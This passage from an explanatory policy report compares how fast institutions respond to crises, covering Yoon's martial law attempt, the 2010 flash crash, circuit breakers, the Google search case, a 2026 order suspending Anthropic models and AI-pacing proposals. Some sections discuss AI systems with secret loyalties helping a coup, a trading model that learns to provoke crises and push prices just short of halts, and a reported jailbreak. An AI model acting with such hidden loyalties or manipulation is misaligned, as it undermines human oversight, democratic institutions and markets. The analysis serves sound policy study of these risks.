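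Better preparation would have increased the risk of a leak. GIGA says the planning began as early as March 2024, in secret meetings between Yoon, his defence minister and a few commanders. To have hundreds of soldiers waiting near the Assembly at 22:25, the plotters would have had to tell many more officers, any of whom could have warned a journalist or a lawmaker. They kept the group small to preserve surprise, and so had to begin mobilising after the speech. The army chief whom Yoon named as martial law commander says he learned of the declaration from television. Yoon also told most of his cabinet at the last minute or not at all.

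Emptying the chamber would not have been enough, because Yoon would then have had to govern a country where his approval rating was about 19% and large crowds were already in the streets. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that had to hand back power because so many parts of society stopped cooperating. But a successful first night would have given Yoon time to arrest his opponents and might have persuaded reluctant officers that he would win. GIGA is probably right that he came closer to success than the vote of 190 to 0 suggests.

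### The slower response through the courts

The vote ended martial law but left Yoon in office as commander-in-chief. South Koreans worried that he would try again, and on 6 December the acting defence minister promised to refuse any such order. The Assembly tried to impeach Yoon the next day but fell short of the 200 votes it needed because all but three members of his party boycotted the session. It impeached him on 14 December with 204 votes, and his powers were suspended that evening, 11 days after he declared martial law.

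The suspension made it safer for the courts to take their time. The Constitutional Court, which had to confirm the impeachment, began with three of its nine seats empty. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to fill them, so the Assembly impeached him as well, and his replacement appointed two judges. The court held eleven hearings and questioned 16 witnesses. On 4 April 2025 it removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none. I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* puts the decision at 114 pages. Korea Pro counts 111 days from the Assembly's vote to the ruling, the longest of any presidential impeachment case. The court had taken 63 days over President Roh Moo-hyun in 2004 and 91 over President Park Geun-hye in 2017.

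Yoon stayed in his residence behind hundreds of bodyguards, who turned back the first attempt to arrest him. Investigators took him into custody on 15 January 2025, and four days later his supporters stormed the courthouse where a judge had approved his continued detention. In June 2025, Lee Jae-myung won the election to replace him.

On 19 February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection. He appealed, and on 29 October prosecutors asked the appeal court for the death penalty. *Two years after martial law* (Hwang, 2026) reports that the verdict is due on 26 January 2027, almost 26 months after the declaration.

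Yoon's other cases have moved at different speeds. The first to reach a final verdict did so in July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included bypassing his cabinet and using his bodyguards to resist arrest (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeal court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23. It found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to create conditions for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

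The courts are still deciding how much each of Yoon's subordinates knew. The Supreme Court has now found for the first time that the martial law was an insurrection, according to the Korean news report *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* (홍, 2026). On 19 November the court also overturned a 15-year sentence for Han Duck-soo, Yoon's former prime minister, and sent the case back to a lower court.

### What AI would change

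*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, raises three concerns: AI systems loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group having sole access to the most capable AI. All three affect how quickly and secretly someone could seize power.

Yoon's attempt suffered because he had to rely on people. A leader who could plan a coup with AI would need fewer human accomplices, so fewer people could leak the plan. The leader could also prepare a large force without telling many officers its purpose, which would weaken the trade-off between secrecy and speed. If that force consisted of robots that followed the commander-in-chief's orders, nobody like Kim would delay it by asking questions. Davidson points out that programming military robots this way might be completely legal under current US law, even though human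 soldiers there strongly oppose breaking the constitution.

Secret loyalties could produce a fait accompli even if most AI systems were not part of the plot. In Filan's interview, Davidson says 10% of the systems could be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The 10% would act, and nobody would stop them in time.

AI could also interfere with what people believe about each other. Lee Jae-myung later said he first thought Yoon's speech was a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, though he quickly learned it was real. But plotters could release fake videos of party leaders accepting martial law or generals pledging their support, and in Singh's theory a few hours of false belief might be enough for them to succeed.

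Fake videos are already easy to make, but armies still need people to occupy a building and hold back a crowd. Without robots that can do this, a president in Yoon's position would depend on soldiers who might stall. The Assembly would still have the legal power to end martial law, but AI might help a president find and detain lawmakers before they could use it.

Davidson also thinks that AI makes slower self-coups more likely. Established democracies have rarely suffered military coups, but elected leaders in Venezuela and Hungary weakened the courts and legislatures over many years. This resembles the salami tactics that states use to take territory, and it leaves opponents without a single decisive moment to respond to. Such leaders have needed many supporters and have had to keep persuading them that each step is justified. They would need those supporters less if AI could do the work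 of officials.

AI could also help defenders respond faster. In South Korea, the soldiers' refusals depended on a few officers who happened to be in the right jobs. Governments could instead require every military AI system to refuse orders to block a legislature, and the systems in every unit would then refuse within seconds. AI systems could also report such orders to lawmakers and courts immediately. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI helping with coups, checks for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. Most of this has to happen in advance, because nobody could inspect an army's software in the 156 minutes the Assembly had.

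The rule that the machines should follow would be difficult to write. "Obey the law" requires a judgement about what the law is, and South Korean judges needed months to reach theirs. "Do nothing if an order is disputed" would have helped the Assembly in 2024, but it would do harm in Davidson's example, where the inactive 90% let the plotters win. A narrower rule might work better in both cases. The machines would never prevent a legislature from meeting, and would stop obeying emergency orders once it had voted to end the emergency. They would also need a way to confirm that the vote was real.

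## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices, already down for the day, fell another 5–6% in less than five minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The fall ended when an automatic rule at a futures exchange in Chicago paused trading for five seconds. This "flash crash" is the best-documented case of machines acting faster than people could respond.

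The crash can show whether a pre-arranged response works when people have no time to decide anything. The exchange's rule took effect automatically, whereas people had to carry out South Korea's rule for ending martial law. The crash can't show how opponents would cope with an actor who wants to win and has studied their defences, because nobody was trying to seize power and the firms whose programs drove prices down had no common plan.

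### The fall by the second

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, reconstructed the afternoon's events in a joint report. The blog Can Turtles Fly reproduces the report's summary in its post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

Much of the crash took place in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion early that morning.

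At 2:32 p.m. the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, as insurance against a fall in the shares it held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had used human traders as well as programs that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

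High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. At 2:41 they began to sell what they had accumulated. There were too few other buyers, so they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume. The fund's program sold in proportion to trading volume, so these trades made it sell faster even without new buyers.

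| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41:00–2:44:59 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's system pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Some individual shares trade for a cent, others for $100,000 |
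| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The absurd prices came from a second breakdown, in individual shares, which began as the first was ending. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or a disaster they hadn't heard about. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together their stops removed most of the buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder bids that some firms posted only because the rules required a quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50.

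That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels. Anyone who had bought Accenture shares for a cent therefore could not keep the gain, no matter how fast they had traded.

### How a five-second pause could work

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes the exchange's safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. If such a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points, or about 0.6%, the exchange stops matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then reopens as it does every morning, with an auction that sets one price from all the orders received.

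By 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained. About 3,700 contracts had changed hands every second over the previous 15 seconds, so at that rate those orders would have lasted less than a third of a second unless others replaced them. The five-second pause gave buyers time to assemble and interrupted the hot-potato trading that had been speeding up the fund's program. That was plenty of time for programs that react in milliseconds, though hardly enough for a person to read a screen. If somebody had needed a minute to decide on a halt, and the price had kept falling as fast as it did in the 15 seconds before the pause, it would have dropped by nearly another 7%.

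The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause. After the pause, it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes while prices were rising. Once buyers had returned, the market could evidently absorb the sale at more than twice the earlier pace.

It is less certain that the pause brought traders back. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the fall. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were stale. The pause and the labelling came so close together that the paper leaves open which one brought traders back, and it allows that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. The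 pause probably contributed much to the recovery, because it acted directly on the market where the fall began, but a single afternoon can't confirm this.

### What caused the crash?

The regulators blamed a large, careless sale in a nervous market. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in the statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, complained that five months of work had produced many impressive graphs but few convincing explanations.

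Either side can find support in the regulators' own figures. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, and the fund accounted for less than half of that. But investors who were adding to their holdings bought only about 50,000. If the fund had not sold its 35,000 and everyone else had acted the same, purchases would have slightly exceeded sales.

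Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how the 16 most active high-frequency accounts traded on 6 May and on the three days before, and found that their trading pattern did not change as prices fell. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On this evidence they did not start the crash, though their selling from 2:41 made it worse.

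Another explanation is that the links between markets failed. Normally, when a large seller pushes the price down in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and resell in others, which connects the seller to buyers in every market. *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that prices for the same share on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash. If arbitrage had stopped working properly, the fund was selling only to people trading E-minis. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, the first shares whose prices diverged were also the first to crash. This explanation mostly fits the regulators' account, since both describe a seller who ran out of buyers.

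In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London. CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders a few price levels away from the market, where others could see them but were unlikely to accept them, and moved them whenever the price moved. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), these orders made up 20–29% of all visible sell orders on 6 May. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million. Because he had helped prosecutors with other cases, a judge later sentenced him to only a year of home detention on top of the four months he had already spent in jail (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010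 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)).

Sarao probably did not cause the crash by himself. He cancelled his orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest fall, and he used the program on more than 400 trading days without another crash like it. Aldrich and colleagues found almost no relationship between sell orders that far from the market price and later price movements, and considered it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. His guilty plea does not show otherwise, because the court order says only that he contributed to an imbalance that contributed to the fall.

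Sarao was deliberately working against other traders, and the automatic safeguards did not stop him. The exchange's rule dealt with an accident in five seconds, but the authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao with manipulation, and he kept trading throughout that time.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but the eighth still ran old code (Varma, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*). That code could no longer tell when it had filled a customer's order, so it kept sending more orders to the market. Knight's system sent over 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 (SEC, 2013).

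Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error. The system hadn't labelled the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff could see that something was wrong but not what. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made those servers run the faulty code as well. They acted quickly on a wrong diagnosis, the mistake John Boyd had in mind when he put orientation above speed.

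WatersTechnology's *Knight Tech Glitch Leads Circuit Breakers to Kick In* reported that some of the new single-share halts triggered. But these halts react to large price moves in one share, and Knight's orders were spread over about 150. The firm could have caught the fault much sooner by comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. The SEC fined it $12 million for lacking that check and for giving employees too little guidance for such an emergency. The losses had already brought Knight close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and a competitor took it over the following year.

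The flash crash and the Knight failure both happened at machine speed. The exchange had decided beforehand what should stop trading, but Knight had not, so its staff had to work out the problem while the firm lost $10 million a minute.

### New limits and halts

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading when prices move too far. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987, but they did not stop trading on 6 May 2010. The first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell slightly less than that. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

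Regulators began with trading halts for individual shares. Two weeks after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said the agency was already working on them with the exchanges.

| Date | Days after the crash | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | 12 | Preliminary report |
| 10 June 2010 | 35 | SEC approves five-minute pauses for S&P 500 shares that move 10% within five minutes |
| 10 September 2010 | 127 | SEC extends the pauses to about 1,000 companies and some funds |
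| 30 September 2010 | 147 | Final report |
| 31 May 2012 | 756 | SEC approves price bands for single shares and new market-wide halts |
| 8 April 2013 | 1,068 | Both begin to take effect |

The first trading pauses came quickly for a regulator, nearly four months before the final report on what had gone wrong. This was sensible, because a halt can work without anyone knowing why prices are falling. A more careful version took almost three years. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, usually 5% either way for large companies, and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. Trading across the whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

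The single-share rule worked badly on 24 August 2015, when it triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders could not tell what a fund was worth while some of its shares were paused. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, had asked for uniform price limits and pauses across all markets for a similar reason. If one market stops and a connected one does not, selling can move to the one that is still open.

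The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days, though it closed down 12% on the 16th. A review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended. They did not produce a rebound like the one in 2010, but there was no reason to expect one, because investors in 2020 had good reason to think companies were worth less, whereas in 2010 prices had fallen without any news to justify it.

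### The rush before a halt

The prospect of a trading halt can also cause the selling that the halt is meant to stop. Suppose an investor can sell now at a 1% discount, or wait and risk a halt, after which they expect to sell at a 5% discount. Selling now is better if the chance of a halt is above 20%. Each investor who sells pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect.

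The clearest example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% only about seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January this took about two minutes. The government suspended the rule that night. The two thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry before the market closed.

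The American evidence is milder. In March 2020 the index never reached the second threshold, six percentage points below the first. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so there was little time for a rush towards the first threshold. The economists Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath studied single-share pauses on the Nasdaq exchange and found that traders did change their behaviour when they expected a pause. The pauses helped prices settle at a sensible level, but trading was more volatile afterwards.

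AI could make such rushes worse. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and then all sell together. It also warned that a model trained to make money could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. Existing circuit breakers offer limited protection against such a model because their thresholds are public. A program that profits from a panic could push prices to just short of a halt, where the magnet effect would lead other traders to sell.

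### The "flash war" comparison

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worries that something similar could happen between armed forces. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says people can't intervene in markets within milliseconds, and asks whether military systems could also interact so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can control it. He calls this a flash war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania makes the same comparison for AI systems that advise commanders, and urges armed forces to learn from the circuit breakers that followed the 2010 crash.

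The danger carries over from markets to war more readily than the remedy does. The Chicago exchange could halt all E-mini trading at once because every order went through its computers and every trader had accepted its rules. Rival states have no such operator above them, and Scharre acknowledged in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

Each state could still build a pause into its own systems, as the share-trading firms had done before 6 May. But prices collapsed furthest where firms stopped separately. Those firms lost little by stopping, whereas a state that pauses while its enemy keeps firing may lose the war. A government that expects this will set the threshold for a pause so high that it rarely triggers. Missile strikes also cannot be undone, unlike the Accenture trades, which the exchanges cancelled that evening.

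According to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, Scharre thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is unlikely but circuit breakers are vital. Rivals would have to agree in peacetime which events should stop which systems, and each would need a way to check that the other's systems really would stop. That seems most feasible for encounters that neither side wants to turn into a war, such as drones from two navies meeting on patrol. It would be much harder in cyberwarfare, which Scharre says already moves at machine speed, because a government that discovers an intrusion may not know which other government to arrange a pause with.

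## How fast regulators act: Google search and the June 2026 order on AI models

The Chicago exchange could stop trading at once because it owned the market and had already written the rule. Governments usually have to prove a case first, often in court. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and waited almost five years for a ruling on how that business must change. In June 2026 it made a leading AI company switch off its two most advanced models, three days after the company released one of them to the public.

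### The Google search case

The case was about Google's payments to be the default search engine. In 2005 Google began sharing advertising revenue with Apple to be the default in Apple's Safari browser. It later made similar deals with other browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers, and in 2021 its payments totaled $26.3 billion. Google's share of American searches rose from about 80% in 2009 to almost 90% in 2020.

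The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, began investigating Google's search business in 2011 and closed the inquiry in January 2013 without suing. The other, the Justice Department, sued 15 years after the Apple deal.

| Date | Months after the complaint | Court case | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2020 | 0 | Justice Department files its complaint | |
| 30 November 2022 | 25 | | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
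| 7 February 2023 | 28 | | Microsoft adds an AI chatbot to its search engine, Bing |
| 12 September 2023 | 35 | Trial opens | |
| 5 August 2024 | 46 | Judge rules that Google broke the law | |
| 31 October 2024 | 48 | | OpenAI adds web search to ChatGPT |
| 21 April 2025 | 54 | Hearing on remedies opens | |
| 2 September 2025 | 58 | Judge rules on remedies | |
| January 2026 | 63 | Google appeals | |

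The two sides spent most of the first three years on discovery, in which each must hand over documents and let the other question its witnesses. The government needed Google's contracts and internal emails, and Google needed to see the evidence against it.

The trial then had to determine whether Google had succeeded by having the best product, which is legal, or by using exclusive contracts to keep rivals out, which is illegal for a monopolist. The judge, Amit Mehta, heard about ten weeks of evidence in autumn 2023 and closing arguments the following May. In August 2024 he ruled, in an opinion of more than 270 pages, that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

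Mehta had split the case in two, so he considered remedies only after that ruling. This added 13 months, but a court can't easily design a remedy before it knows which conduct was illegal. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser. Mehta refused to order the sale, partly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, but allowed it to keep paying to be the default search engine. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February. The federal appeals court in Washington has both appeals and could still throw out either ruling.

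Delay helped Google because search engines improve by learning from what people search for and click on. Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. While the case continued, Google kept collecting the data that made its lead hard to reverse, which is why the remedy includes data sharing.

### Did competitors respond sooner than the court?

In his remedies ruling, Mehta wrote that generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, had "changed the course of this case". Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google, and investors were putting so much money into AI companies that some might outbid Google for default placement. He took these changes as a reason for restraint, and admitted that predicting the future was not a judge's strength.

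ChatGPT appeared 20 months before the liability ruling and 33 months before the remedies ruling, so a competitor entered before the court acted. But OpenAI took a long time too, releasing the product that worried Google seven years after its founding in December 2015. Before the founding, Sam Altman, now its chief executive, had written to Elon Musk that it would be good for someone other than Google to build advanced AI first. ChatGPT also relied on a language model design that Google's own researchers had published in 2017.

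Competing with Google through an ordinary search engine had gone badly. A former head of Google's advertising business co-founded Neeva, an ad-free search engine, in 2019 and closed it to consumers in 2023. OpenAI did better because people wanted its product for other reasons, and it also answered questions.

Neither OpenAI nor the court has stopped Google yet. Mehta noted that no existing rival had taken market share from Google and no new company had entered general search. In May 2025 an Apple executive testified that searches in Safari had fallen for the first time, and Google's parent company lost more than 7% of its market value that day. But Google's search revenue grew from about $198 billion in 2024 to about $225 billion in 2025. Google had put AI answers at the top of its results, and in January 2026 Apple chose Google's Gemini models for a new version of its voice assistant, Siri.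 The response lag, counted from the Apple deal in 2005, has passed 20 years.

Entrants may still need the court's help to compete with Google. An OpenAI executive testified that Google had refused to let OpenAI use its search results. The remedies ruling could give companies like OpenAI some access to them. Its ban on exclusive contracts also covers Gemini, so Google can't win the chatbot market with the kind of deals it used in search. If Mehta had ruled in 2022, his remedy would probably have covered only search engines.

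### Three days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes as the publicly accessible version of Claude Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, as Tech Policy Press explains, so it switched both models off for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it did so that same evening.

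Commerce could act this quickly because it already had the legal power. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access to that technology inside the United States can also count as an export. Normally the department publishes a rule that applies to everyone, but it can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

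The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows "is-informed" letters. One department could decide alone to send such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later said that it doesn't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review licence applications (S&P Global).

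Two weeks earlier this might have looked unlikely, because on 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing advanced models and expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. An article in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no plausible statutory basis. Commerce avoided that problem by using a statute that Congress had passed eight years earlier for other purposes.

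The government was slower than a count from the release date suggests. Anthropic had announced in April that an earlier Mythos model was unusually good at hacking and had restricted it to selected organisations. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. By 9 June officials had little left to do except decide, because they had spent about two months learning what these models could do.

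Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers began to regain access to the models the next day, 19 days after losing it.

### What the speed cost

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and that it mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the flaws found this way were minor, and that other public models could find them too. Kessler replied that Commerce had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks, and that the government assesses such models independently.

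Outsiders have little basis for deciding who was right. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak trivial, and the government never published its evaluation. The end of the ban doesn't settle the question, because officials could have lifted it because a real danger had been fixed or because they realised they had overreacted. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

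The legal authority also has a weak point. When a model answers a question from abroad, the model itself never leaves the company's computers, so the company may not be exporting anything, according to Harvard Law Review. No court ruled on this before Commerce withdrew the letter. The 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual requirements of public notice and court review, and the public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

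In its search case, Google saw the evidence, questioned witnesses and got a reasoned ruling that it could appeal. Anthropic got none of these before it had to comply with the June 2026 order. Commentators with very different politics objected. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the model's release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice.

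OpenAI's next steps support that argument. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says OpenAI had surely noticed what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but kept it secret. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers or who may read it.

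Secrecy also makes it harder to tell a safety measure from a favour or a punishment. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts since February. The Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. But it warns that a president with this power could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other. The power to stop any AI company within hours is a strong check on those companies, but there also needs to be some limit on how the government uses it.

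A fast decision doesn't have to be this opaque. The June order was easy to reverse, so it needed less proof than the sale of Chrome would have. But the government could still have been required to give its evidence to the company within days and to a judge within weeks, or let the ban expire. Conner recommends something close to this in the Center for American Progress article: a temporary power for the president, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn an order. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

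### What the order could not stop

The June order shows that a government can take a product off the market quickly, which is easier than undoing a company's lead. Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and chose to obey. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. A letter to the developer could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

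The order also covered only foreign nationals. As Anthropic describes it, the wording did not stop American employees from using Mythos 5 to develop its successor. This internal use matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a company could pull far ahead without releasing anything. Regulators would need a different legal power to stop it, and they would first need to know it was happening.

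### The EU's longer timetable

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The European Union's AI Act is a good test of the comparison because the EU started regulating AI earlier than almost anyone else.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It sorted AI systems by what people used them for, with strict duties for uses such as hiring or policing. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and fitted this scheme badly, because people can use one chatbot for almost anything. The European Parliament and the member states had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the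 proposal.

Most duties started later still. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could begin to enforce them only in August 2026. The duties for high-risk uses were also due that month, but the EU postponed them after technical standards ran late and companies complained about the burden. They now apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal, or from August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

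Some of this time improved the law. An act passed in 2021 would have had no rules for the models that worry people most today. Companies also need notice before they can comply with anything complicated. But the technology changed faster than legislators could amend the text, and they will have the same problem with the next change.

Slow legislation can still create powers that regulators can use quickly. The AI Act allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Similarly, the American export law of 2018 made the letter of June 2026 possible. Regulators could act in three days that June because Congress had already passed the law, though it did not have AI models like Mythos in mind.

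### Slowing the front-runner

If responses are hard to speed up, the alternative is to slow down what prompts them. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. The essay was about accidents and misuse as well as power, but a slower pace would also give rivals and governments longer to react.

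Amodei (2026) followed on 30 November with principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier (leading-edge) model and let outsiders test it. They would also have to give independent evaluators inside the company roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, through a defined process. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

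The proposal most directly about speed is a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait, which is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

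Anthropic has taken smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for such research. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work, and it fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

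*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei considers six weeks very substantial when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right about the effect on Anthropic's position in the race, since a full six-week delay would halve a three-month lead.

But the delay gives the rest of the world very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He based the estimate on the group's model of AI progress and thinks it is slightly too low. The estimate is so small mainly because research and development continue. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks finding better training methods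 to use when the run starts in January, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

Slowing one company therefore helps rival developers more than it helps regulators. Rivals get a real chance to catch up, which makes it harder for that company to dominate. Regulators gain almost nothing, because a dangerous model still arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

### How much time a waiting period buys

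A waiting period also delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research twice as fast as the old one. In a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do what would have taken 30 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. In general, if the new model would make research g times as fast, a wait of w days delays research by w × (1 − 1/g) days.

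| Speed of research with the new model (old model = 1) | Days lost to a 14-day wait | Days lost to a 60-day wait | Days lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
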